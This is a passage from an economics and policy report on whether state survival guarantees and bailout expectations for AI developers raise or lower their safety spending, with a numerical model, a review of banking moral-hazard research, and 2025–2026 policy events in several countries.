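# Whether state guarantees of survival for national AI developers reduce their investment in safety

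## What a survival guarantee is and what AI developers have been offered

A survival guarantee is a state's promise, explicit or merely expected, that it will not let a company go out of business. States have long made such promises. Britain kept the East India Company in business with subsidies and protective laws in the 1770s, and the US government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and the big carmakers in 2008 and 2009. Leicht compares these cases to the position of today's AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. Governments rely on these companies for national strength, and the companies need very large sums to keep operating. Some have grown so big that their collapse could hurt the wider economy.

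The usual objection to a state rescue is that taxpayers pay for it. Another is that an AI developer that the state will not let fail may see less reason to spend money on preventing harm from its systems.

A survival guarantee may lead an AI developer to invest less in safety, but the opposite is nearly as easy to argue. If a disaster cannot close a company, its owners have less reason to avoid one. But a company fighting for survival needs a product on sale before its cash runs out, and it can easily cut work that prevents a harm three years away when nobody knows whether it will exist by then. On this second view, a guarantee lets the company plan further ahead and do some of the safety work it would otherwise cut. Both accounts could be true of the same company, the first while it is rich and the second when it is nearly broke.

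No known study measures which effect is larger in AI companies. The existing measurements come from banks, airlines, factories and power plants, and may not hold for AI companies.

### The terms

Safety investment here means the money, staff and computing power that a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to make harm from its systems less likely. Delay may be the largest sacrifice. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months of testing spends a modest sum on testers but gives its rivals two more months to compete. Chips running safety tests are also unavailable for training the next model. Counting only safety staff would miss most of this investment.

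Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It requires no bad intent, only a person who responds to incentives. *Jensen Huang's bail-out will not be the AI boom's last*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says that a bank that expects a bailout should take more risk. Applying this to AI safety requires a further step that people often skip, because the bank's risk is financial and its own investors would have lost the money. An AI developer with a guarantee might likewise borrow recklessly to build data centres but leave its safety team unchanged. Evidence is needed to show whether financial recklessness and carelessness about harm to outsiders go together.

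The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related idea, the soft budget constraint. He used it to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year and keep operating: the state always covered their losses. A firm's budget constraint is hard when its spending has to fit its income and soft when its managers expect someone outside to pay for its losses. Managers who expect help plan differently before any arrives, so a government can soften a firm's budget constraint without paying anything or passing a law.

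Continuation value is what the owners expect to earn if the company stays in business, and therefore what they lose if it closes. The higher it is, the more reason they have to avoid anything that might close the company, so the owners of a company with a week's cash left have little reason for caution. A survival guarantee raises continuation value by making the company's future more secure, but it may also weaken the owners' reason for caution if it promises to protect that value whatever they do.

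Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. If a developer with assets of $50 billion builds a system that causes $500 billion in damage, its owners lose at most the $50 billion. The remaining $450 billion falls on the victims, or on the state if it chooses to help them. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. The private incentive to prevent the largest accidents is therefore incomplete even without a guarantee, and a guarantee can only weaken it further.

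### What the state can protect a company against

State backing comes in several legal forms, and they cover different losses.

| Form of backing | What the state does | Loss that it covers | Does it promise survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Repays lenders if the company cannot | Lenders' losses on that loan | No, though it keeps credit flowing |
| Equity stake | Buys or receives shares | None by contract | No, but it gives the state a reason to step in |
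| Purchase contract | Commits to buy goods or services | Weak demand, up to the size of the contract | No |
| Expected bailout | Commits to nothing in law | Possibly any loss | Yes, if the expectation is right |
| Liability indemnity | Pays damages that the company would owe | Claims after an accident | Only against ruin by lawsuits |

A loan guarantee protects the lender first. The company benefits because banks charge less interest when the Treasury backs the debt, and they also have less reason to scrutinize how the company is run. If the state takes an equity stake, it risks losing its own investment, because shareholders are paid last when a company fails. It therefore has a direct financial interest in keeping the company going, whatever the contract says.

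The only full survival guarantee in the table is the one with no legal text. Economists call it an implicit guarantee, a rescue that investors and managers expect but no law promises. Its strength depends on their beliefs, so it is hard to measure and a stray remark can easily change it.

Some critics use the word bailout more broadly. The Open Markets Institute, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply the covert label to a bill on energy and data-centre construction that the US Senate passed in November 2026, though they acknowledge that it does not explicitly commit taxpayers to a bailout. Scherer also wrote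 the Open Markets Institute report, so the two sources are not independent. The broader usage is reasonable in that a tax break can keep a struggling firm alive as surely as a grant. For the question of safety spending, however, cheaper electricity and faster permits are closer to a subsidy than to a guarantee, because they benefit every developer, healthy or failing, and do not prevent any of them from going bankrupt.

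The kind of trouble that triggers state help matters more than the legal form of the help. Suppose a developer has signed long contracts for computing capacity, its revenue disappoints, its lenders refuse to extend its loans, and the government steps in. This is a business rescue, meaning state help after a company runs out of money for reasons unrelated to safety. Better safety work would not have prevented the trouble, and a promise of help in this case does not change the penalty for causing harm.

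Now suppose the same developer's system causes more damage than the company can pay for, and the government steps in again. This is an accident rescue, meaning state help for a company ruined by harm that its own product caused. The argument that guarantees weaken safety is most direct here, because the rescue removes the loss that safety spending would have avoided. The argument needs extra steps for a business rescue, which may instead strengthen safety.

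Governments can separate business failure from accidents in a contract, but they will find this harder in a crisis. After an accident, a developer may lose customers and funding and run out of money like any other company. The standard reason for a rescue also covers both cases. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told a commission on the financial crisis that the damage a disorderly failure would do to the economy far outweighs the cost of preventing it (quoted in Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?*, 2026). If that reasoning holds for a developer whose revenue fell short, it holds equally for one whose product did great harm. An implicit guarantee that people first imagine for business trouble may therefore extend to accidents, unless someone has credibly said in advance that it will not.

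### The record in the United States

The public argument began in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. In the terms above, this was close to a loan guarantee. According to the Open Markets Institute, she cited AI's economic importance and the need to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, answered that a bailout was not on the table, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disowned the idea. Leicht says the affair was over in a few days.

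Sacks's refusal ruled out a promise to one firm but left room for a promise to the industry. His position, as Leicht summarises it, was that the government cares about AI but has no particular stake in OpenAI. A developer that could still fail on its own keeps its reasons for caution, even if Washington would never let the whole sector go under. Leicht doubts that anyone could maintain this distinction in practice. OpenAI has tied itself to chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments through so many deals that he finds it hard to picture the company failing while the rest of the industry carries on.

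Weeks after the refusal, Sacks posted that investment in AI accounted for half of the growth in US output, that a reversal would risk recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards." The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power and wrote its report to oppose any rescue, counts the post among early hints of one. The post contains no offer, but implicit guarantees consist of investors' guesses about what a government would do in a crash, and an investor could reasonably have taken some comfort from the post.

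In late October 2025, days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had written to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to more of the AI supply chain, and to use grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand in the United States. Critics took the letter as proof that OpenAI wanted a bailout despite its denial. Leicht thinks they misread it, and the text better supports his reading, because the loans and guarantees were for manufacturers of data-centre equipment. OpenAI was asking for an industrial subsidy, which would benefit it by making equipment cheaper and more plentiful. This differs from a promise of survival because a guarantee for a factory would not keep OpenAI in business if its customers left.

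Leicht argues that a company benefits from looking too big to fail even if no bailout is coming. The impression gives politicians a reason to keep supporting the industry, because they do not want to preside over a crash, and it reassures lenders and partner governments who are nervous about risky data-centre projects. If he is right, a developer can get much of the benefit of a guarantee, in cheaper borrowing and friendlier policy, without having been promised one.

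Leicht also doubts that the rescue would come. Governments save companies for jobs or for strategic value, he argues, and OpenAI employs few people, most of them in California, which no presidential candidate needs to court. The strategic case would look weak when the company needed it, because missing its revenue targets would cast doubt on the importance of its product. Other firms could take over the chips and the engineers, and AI is unpopular with voters. These are good reasons, but Leicht was writing when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. By March 2026 they valued it at $840 billion, according to the Open Markets Institute, which adds that roughly 60% of Americans own stock and that eight technology companies, most of them deeply exposed to AI, made up 36% of the S&P 500. A crash would now affect many voters who have never thought about AI policy.

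#### Shares for the government

The precedent for federal ownership is the chip maker Intel, in which the government took a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that by late October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to acquire shares later), for a total of about $30 billion. Many of the deals came with loans or supply agreements. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (1 December 2026) counted companies instead of deals.

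The Intel deal, as Mint describes it, does not promise that Intel will survive, but it gave the government a large stake in the company. The stake peaked at $61 billion and fell to roughly $41 billion after the autumn chip selloff, a paper loss to the public of about a third within weeks. An owner with that much at risk may well act to protect it, and Intel's lenders can anticipate this.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were discussing a plan for public stakes in AI developers, under which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, cites a CNBC report that the White House had been talking to Altman about the plan for more than a year and that OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund whose profits would go to Americans. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50% stake days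 earlier, and Trump said that he and Sanders were not so far apart on economics. Trump told reporters that a public partnership would be "a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. A month later, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, relayed a report of talks about a 5% stake. Altman also suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into the fund.

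In late November, Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) still described the 5% stake only as something Altman had discussed proposing. Unlike Intel, which received federal money in its deal, OpenAI would give shares away without getting capital in return, so the plan does not look like an attempt to secure a rescue fund. But it might give the government, and perhaps millions of households expecting a dividend, a reason to want OpenAI's shares to hold their value. Over time, that could become an implicit guarantee, though nobody involved has described it as one.

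#### What the Treasury has said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken about the AI companies repeatedly, and his statements concern more than one risk.

In mid-September 2026 Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI developers a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", and that the best guarantee of safety was to hold them liable for what they build. He repeated the point on CNBC a week later, saying that the government would not take over responsibility from the companies and that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). These remarks are the clearest refusal of accident protection in the American record. Bessent was also claiming that liability makes developers careful and that removing it would make them less so, which is the theory this report examines.

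Bessent's account of what the companies had asked for was less precise. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* traces it to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, who had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety while the industry worked out voluntary standards. Letting rivals talk to each other is a much smaller concession than giving them immunity from damages. But OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, so the charge had some basis. On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, so the administration's position did not stay consistent for long.

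On 21 October, Bessent told investors at a closed conference in New York that he saw no systemic problem in the AI boom, according to three attendees who spoke to the *Financial Times*. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) summarises the report, and UDN's *AI泡沫風險？* covers it at greater length. A week later he said that the Treasury was watching the financing of AI infrastructure closely and did not regard it as a problem at all (etnet, *貝森特淡化AI融資泡沫及高債息憂慮*, 2026). He did not say what he would do if a problem arose, so these remarks neither offer a business rescue nor rule one out.

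Then on 20 November, as the market fell sharply, he told CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead over China and that "in effect, they are our shield" against foreign AI. He spoke of innovation, access to the best chips and "smart policy", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* reports no mention of a bailout. But this is the strategic-value argument that saved Lockheed, and his department would probably run a rescue. Like Sacks's refusal a year before, his statement concerned the developers as a group.

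#### Congress and the market

Some members of Congress want it to rule out a rescue in writing. On 28 October 2026, *The American Prospect* revealed a draft House resolution by Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. According to the text quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, Congress would refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions facing collapse because of acute stress in the AI market. The resolution would be nonbinding, and its sponsors had not yet introduced it. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won control.

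The draft is triggered by stress in the AI market, which means falling share prices and unpaid debts, so it is aimed at business rescues. The quoted words would not cover a developer that ruined itself through an accident in a calm market. The lawmakers were thinking about the 2008 financial crisis, as their preamble makes plain. On the reasoning above, they would be ruling out the kind of rescue that does less direct damage to safety incentives.

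On 5 November, a fall in stocks tied to data centres took the S&P 500 down by more than 3% during the day (Associated Press, *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). On 20 November the index lost 3.7%, which left it more than 10% below its record of 6 October. Some on Wall Street called it panic (Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026). Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, closed 14% lower. Anthropic, which had made the largest public share offering in history the day before, dropped 8.5% but stayed above its offer price (The New Indian Express, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*). The same day, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called on lawmakers to rule out any public money for the industry (Common Dreams).

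The government provided no public money, but Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned earlier in November over a personal scandal that also raised questions about restricted chips reaching China, and the company's shares had fallen by more than 30% since the news broke. The board first turned down his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vance intervened. The shares rose more than 31% in a day. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He said afterwards that he had also thought about a federal stake in Nvidia and that it was probably not too late, but Mint found no decision and no talks.

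Critics called this the first government bailout of the AI industry, but "bailout" does not fit well because the government paid nothing and Nvidia was in no danger of closing. Nvidia also sells chips to AI developers and is not primarily one itself. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) groups the episode with Intel and U.S. Steel as another case of an administration intervening in private companies, which seems more accurate.

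This case is still the best evidence so far on Leicht's claim that governments do not rescue companies for their market value. A president overrode a board while the company's falling shares were dragging the whole market down, although the reason he gave was the contest with China. The trouble had started with conduct rather than weak demand, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hoped that Washington would help a developer through a bad year but let it fail after misconduct. But this is a single case, and a politician would find a costly rescue after mass harm to the public far harder to defend than a phone call about a chief executive.

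### Other countries

Outside the United States, governments have mostly invested in AI developers or supplied them with computing power, and explicit promises of survival are hard to find.

France comes nearest to having a single national champion in Mistral, a Paris company that develops its own language models. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round of September 2025, but the largest investor by far was ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. The French armed forces ministry has since signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models. The French state is therefore a minority shareholder and a customer, and neither role obliges it to save the company. However, French governments have a long history of saving companies that they regard as national assets, and Mistral's lenders will know that. The European Union's InvestAI plan of February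 2025 included €20 billion for very large computing sites, which would supply capacity to European developers in general.

In 2025 the British government set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit, which is meant to invest in British AI companies and help them get computing power. The funding resembles venture capital, and an investor who spreads that much money over a number of young companies can expect some of them to fail.

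South Korea has moved furthest from a survival guarantee. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and gave them access to chips, data and support for hiring. Regular reviews were to eliminate teams until about two were left. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two of the five, including the team from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver can survive without the programme because it has plenty of other business, but the removal of the best-known contender showed the remaining teams that they could not count on continued state support.

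China supplies capital on a larger scale and through more channels. It started a chip fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024 and a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in early 2025, and city funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and elsewhere have invested in the model developer Zhipu. None of this is a published promise that a given developer will survive, and China has many competing developers. Even so, investors have often expected Chinese authorities to support favoured firms. That expectation proved partly right for the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, which defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-run reorganisation. It survived under new, state-backed owners, but its old controlling shareholders lost the company.

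In the Gulf, the state often owns the AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain in May 2025, and Abu Dhabi created the investment firm MGX in 2024. MGX has also invested in American developers, including OpenAI and xAI, but it cannot guarantee their survival. Humain needs no legal guarantee because the state already bears its losses, and it will survive for as long as the state is willing to fund it. This is very close to the arrangement Kornai described in socialist factories.

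## How a guarantee changes the return on safety spending

Spending on safety makes a company's owners less likely to lose the company. A survival guarantee can raise or lower the value of this protection to them, and a simple model shows when each happens.

### A model with one company

Suppose a company spends an amount s on safety, and the chance of a ruinous accident is

p(s) = p₀ · exp(−s/c)

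Here p₀ is the chance of an accident if the company spends nothing on safety, and c measures how expensive safety is. Every additional 0.69c of spending halves the chance, so early precautions remove much more risk than later ones. If the owners lose L in an accident, the company chooses its safety spending s to minimise s + p(s)·L, the sum of that spending and the expected loss.

An extra dollar of safety spending reduces the expected loss by p(s)·L/c. The company keeps spending while this saving is more than a dollar and stops when it is exactly a dollar. At that point the chance of an accident has fallen to c/L. Solving for s gives

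s* = c · ln(p₀·L / c)

This holds only if p₀·L is larger than c. Otherwise even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the company spends nothing.

A guarantee enters the model through L:

L = (1 − a) · (1 − q(1 − b)) · V

V is the continuation value. The company fails for business reasons with probability q, and the state then rescues it with probability b. The company therefore either avoids business failure or is rescued from it with probability 1 − q(1 − b). The state rescues the company after an accident with probability a. Owners lose nothing if it does, so L contains the factor 1 − a.

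Owners often lose something in a real rescue, so a is better read as the chance of a rescue multiplied by the share of their value that the owners keep. If the state is certain to save the company but takes 90% of the shares, a is 0.1. The same goes for b.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, so a bad year for revenue does not make an accident more likely. It also assumes that safety spending does not change q, although in reality it uses up cash. L excludes damages to outsiders, which a judgment-proof company could not pay in full anyway.

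### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, the company is worth $100 billion to its owners if it survives (V), and it has a 40% chance of failing for business reasons (q = 0.4). Without safety spending, it has a 10% chance of a ruinous accident (p₀ = 0.1). The value of c is $1 billion.

| Guarantee | Owners' loss in an accident | Safety spending | Remaining chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
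| None | $60bn | $1.79bn | 1.7% |
| Certain business rescue | $100bn | $2.30bn | 1.0% |
| Certain business rescue and an 80% chance of accident rescue | $20bn | $0.69bn | 5.0% |
| An 80% chance of accident rescue only | $12bn | $0.18bn | 8.3% |

If rescue from business failure is certain, safety spending rises by more than a quarter. Adding a probable rescue after an accident cuts it to well under half of what the company would spend with no guarantee. The effects are opposite because the return on safety spending depends on how much better off the owners are without an accident than with one. A business rescue widens that gap by making the company more likely to be alive and valuable when there has been no accident. An accident rescue narrows it by improving the owners' position after an accident.

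If rescue from business failure is certain, the two effects cancel when the chance of rescue after an accident (a) equals the chance of business failure (q). The company in the example spends more on safety under the whole package if its owners put the chance of accident rescue below 40%. For a healthy company with a 5% chance of business failure, a 6% chance of accident rescue is enough to reduce safety spending overall.

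A government may be unable to separate the two kinds of rescue. Suppose it therefore offers the same chance of rescue, g, in both cases. If q is 50% or less, any such guarantee lowers safety spending. At a weaker company, where q is higher, a guarantee can raise it. If q is 80%, for example, a g of 37.5% raises spending from $0.69 billion to $1.14 billion, but a g above 75% lowers it to less than $0.69 billion.

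The changes in the table depend much more on the guess about c than on the guesses about V and p₀. As long as the company spends something on safety in both cases, the change in its spending is proportional to c and otherwise depends only on the ratio between the two values of L. A company worth ten times as much would spend more on safety in every case, but if business rescue were certain, it would still add the same $0.51 billion.

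For a company like this one, a guarantee can also reduce safety spending by more than it can increase it. Business rescue can add at most $0.51 billion, while accident rescue can remove the entire safety budget. If business rescue is certain and accident rescue has a 90% chance, the company spends nothing on safety. Business rescue can add more at a company that is close to failing. If q is 90%, the company spends nothing on safety without a guarantee and $2.30 billion with certain business rescue.

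### Put options, franchise value and the value effect

Economists worked out both halves of this argument for banks decades ago. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated a guarantee as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price however far its market value has fallen. If a bank's assets are worth less than its debts, the owners can in effect hand the assets to the guarantor, who pays the creditors in full. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, Merton showed that the standard formula for pricing options also gives the cost of insuring bank deposits. Under that formula, an option is worth more when the underlying asset is more volatile.

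Suppose a bank has assets of $100 and owes $90, so its owners have $10. They can swap the assets for a gamble that pays $130 or $70 with equal chances. If they win, they keep $40 after paying the debt. If they lose, they get nothing and the guarantor covers the missing $20. The gamble is worth no more on average than the original assets, but it doubles the owners' expected wealth to $20. The extra $10 is the guarantor's expected loss. Without a guarantee, lenders who expected the gamble would demand a higher interest rate.

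American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. If the option created by the guarantee were the only influence on risk-taking, bankers should have become reckless much earlier. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) proposed an explanation and tested it on bank data. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, was valuable while competition was weak, and a banker who gambled could lose it. Growing competition reduced the value of charters, and banks responded with riskier assets and less capital. Charter value, also called franchise value, corresponds to V in the model. The same guarantee can therefore encourage little extra risk at a company with a lot to lose and much more at one with thin profits.

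A guarantee can also raise franchise value. The working paper *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella 1999; journal version, Cordella and Levy Yeyati 2003) studies a central bank that commits in advance to rescue banks only after certain events, such as an adverse macroeconomic shock. It finds that this promise makes a bank's future more secure, so its owners take better care of it. This "value effect" reduces risk-taking by more than moral hazard increases it. In the terms used here, b is high and a is close to zero.

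The result depends on the shock being outside the bank's control. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016) argue in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking* that insuring shareholders or managers against a risk they fully control can only worsen their incentives. The pessimistic and optimistic theories therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different risks.

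*Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) models two banks that each face two risks. Each bank can reduce the risk on its own loans by monitoring its borrowers, at a cost, but it can also fail through contagion when the other bank fails, however careful it has been. Protection against contagion gives a bank more reason to monitor, because it is more likely to survive to benefit. The paper compares the bank to a passenger on a plane that is likely to crash, who has little reason to worry about cholesterol without a parachute. If one bank's failure always destroyed the other, neither would monitor its borrowers at all.

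A bailout in this model stops contagion but leaves the owners of the failed bank with a share of the profits they would have earned. The promise of a bailout makes banks more careful when contagion is likely and that share is small. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski warn against reading this as a general defence of bailouts. Their result applies best to a banking system close to a crisis, with rules that leave little for the owners of failed banks.

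An AI developer's business risk only partly resembles contagion. A developer can do little about a market panic that begins at another company, but it chooses how much to borrow and how many long-term contracts for computing capacity to sign. A promise of business rescue may lead it to do more of both. In the example, a 50% chance of business rescue would raise the owners' loss in an accident from $60 billion to $80 billion. But if the company borrows so much in response that its chance of business failure doubles to 80%, the loss falls back to $60 billion. The guarantee then leaves safety spending unchanged and makes the company much more fragile.

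Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski also model banks that can pay to protect themselves from contagion, and find that banks do less of this when they expect a bailout. Their main result still holds if protection is so expensive that banks would buy little of it anyway. This condition seems doubtful for AI developers, who could reduce their exposure directly by signing fewer contracts. But doing so would also slow them down, which could be a serious disadvantage in a race to build better models.

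Guarantees for lenders can either increase or reduce a bank's monitoring of its loans. Cordella and colleagues model a government that protects a bank's creditors but not its shareholders. The bank pays less interest, so it earns more if its loans succeed and has more reason to monitor them. But guaranteed creditors no longer charge the bank more when it takes more risk. Extending the guarantee to more creditors therefore reduces monitoring if enough of the unprotected creditors had been watching the bank closely and adjusting their rates. The threshold was 38.5% of unprotected creditors in one numerical example, though Cordella and colleagues treat their simulations as qualitative.

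The result is much less favourable if the bank can also choose how much to borrow, because guarantees lead it to hold less capital, and in simulations the extra borrowing makes it riskier overall. Capital requirements can limit this effect for banks. AI developers have no equivalent requirement, so a loan guarantee might well lead them to borrow more until the benefit of cheaper interest disappeared. This inference comes from banking theory, and lenders to an AI developer may be better or worse than bank creditors at noticing safety risks.

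### Market incentives without bankruptcy

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a different explanation for AI companies' safety spending. In its setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

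The provider in the basic model invests in safety because a safer AI model saves its customers money, which lets it charge them more. It does not pay for accidents directly. It gets only part of those savings through bargaining, so it may invest less than would maximise total industry profit. The competing firms generally invest more than that level, because each gains at its rivals' expense when it has fewer accidents. But strong competition can reduce total safety investment by lowering the firms' profits, which is close to Keeley's argument about banks.

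Tsoy's main model does not include bankruptcy or state rescue. A provider can leave the market if strict regulation would make its profits negative, but it does not risk sudden ruin. The analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, so the results do not show how a survival guarantee would change safety spending. A guarantee might still matter if providers could fail. A provider that could close before collecting its fees would expect a lower return on safety spending, and a promise to rescue it from business failure would restore some of that return. A promise to rescue it after an accident would change little, because no accident in this model is large enough to ruin the provider.

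Tsoy's paper assumes that the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety data, in line with measurements of how AI systems improve with more data. To check the arithmetic above with a curve of this kind, suppose that the chance of a ruinous accident halves whenever safety spending doubles. The best level of spending then rises with the square root of L. Certain business rescue still raises it by 29%, and adding an 80% chance of accident rescue leaves it 42% below the level with no guarantee. The exponential curve gave the same rise but a fall of 61%, so the shape of the curve affects the size of the fall but not its direction.

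### Where the model may mislead

Managers usually set safety budgets, and they can lose from an accident even when owners do not. If a state might rescue a company after an accident but dismiss its chief executive, the chief executive has good reason to prevent accidents even if the shareholders have become careless. Cordella and colleagues recommend rescue terms of this kind, which replace the board and leave the old shareholders with nothing. But even without a state guarantee, a manager who plans to sell her shares and leave within two years may care little about the company's value in ten years.

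Some founders of AI companies say that they care about more than money. Suppose a founder counts the harm an accident would do to other people as a further loss of $50 billion, which no rescue could make up for. The company in the example would then spend $2.40 billion on safety without a guarantee, and $1.95 billion with certain business rescue and an 80% chance of accident rescue. That is a cut of $0.45 billion, compared with $1.10 billion when only money counts. But other aims can weaken a founder's reasons to spend on safety. If she believes that the world will be safer when her company wins, she may see every month of testing as a danger in itself.

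Founders may also misjudge the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes overconfidence as common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. If the company in the example believes that its chance of an accident without precautions is 2% when it is really 10%, it spends only $0.18 billion on safety with no guarantee and nothing with the full package. A guarantee that would be tolerable for a well-informed company could therefore eliminate an overconfident company's already small safety budget.

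#### Gambling for survival

A company close to bankruptcy may go beyond neglecting safety and look for risks to take, because a gamble that succeeds saves the company and one that fails costs the owners almost nothing extra. Suppose a developer has six weeks of cash left and a finished model. If it tests the model properly, it has a 10% chance of staying in business and a 1% chance of a ruinous accident. If it skips the tests and releases the model at once, those chances rise to 30% and 10%. If the company is worth $100 billion when it stays in business and avoids an accident, testing is worth $9.9 billion to the owners and skipping the tests is worth $27 billion.

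If the state is certain to rescue the company from business failure, testing becomes the better choice. Testing is then worth $99 billion and skipping the tests $90 billion, because the company no longer needs the early release to survive. If the state also offers an 80% chance of rescue after an accident, the gap shrinks from $9 billion to $1.8 billion, and a modest commercial advantage from an early release could again favor skipping the tests. Business rescue must also leave the owners something, because shareholders who expect to be wiped out have a strong reason to gamble before the rescue comes.

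Industrial pollution provides some evidence that companies behave this way. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed roughly 350 US firms that held water pollution permits and eventually went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, their rate of releasing pollutants beyond permitted limits rose by 50%. After they filed, compliance returned to its level from well before the filing. American bankruptcy law holds off creditors while a company reorganises, so relief from financial pressure may explain the recovery, but court supervision could too. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) likewise found that oil and gas firms polluted more intensively as they became more financially distressed. Polluting saves these firms money now and may bring penalties later, so it is a fair analogy for skipping tests, though the harm is much more familiar.

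The model above also understates the pressure on a weak company because it assumes that safety spending does not change q. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric (2017) in which spending on care makes failure from poor profits more likely. When poor profits are the main threat, companies take less care than their limited assets alone would predict. When accident costs are the main threat, they may take more care than is efficient. This strengthens the case for business rescue, which would raise the benefit of safety spending and also remove the risk that the spending itself causes the company to fail.

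Two limits of Evans and Gilpatric's model matter for AI. They assume that profits cluster around a single most likely value, but accept that a major product launch may instead end in either great success or failure, in which case a company's care need not rise or fall steadily with its assets. Trout adds that their model suits harm to outsiders better than harm to customers, because a safer product may sell better. An AI developer can cause both kinds of harm, so some of its safety work may help it survive commercially even without a guarantee.

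#### Accidents that nobody could rescue

The worst accidents that people fear from AI might leave no company to rescue and no state able to rescue it. For such accidents a is zero whatever a government has promised, so the promise gives the owners no reason to neglect them. Suppose a quarter of ruinous accidents are of this kind. An 80% chance of rescue after the others then protects the owners in only 60% of all ruinous accidents. If the state is certain to rescue the business after those other accidents, the company in the example spends $1.39 billion on safety, twice the $0.69 billion it would spend if the state could always help.

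This is only slightly reassuring, because limited liability had already left the owners with too little financial reason to prevent such an accident. Many precautions, such as a security team, also protect against both large and small accidents. If a developer cuts that team because it expects help after small accidents, it also raises the chance of the worst ones.

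## What banks did when guarantees were given or withdrawn

Governments have guaranteed banks for so long that economists can compare how banks behave with and without protection. Comparing rescued banks with other banks is misleading, because governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, and these look reckless even if they were only unlucky. To measure the effect of a guarantee, researchers need something that changes a bank's chance of rescue but is unrelated to how its managers run it.

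### Expected rescues at German banks

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, tested whether German banks with a better chance of rescue got into distress more often. A distressed bank either received fresh capital or disappeared in a merger, and the outcome depended partly on regional politics. Rescues were rarer around state elections and more common in states with a record of earlier rescues. Dam and Koetter used facts like these to estimate the chance of rescue for every bank, including healthy ones.

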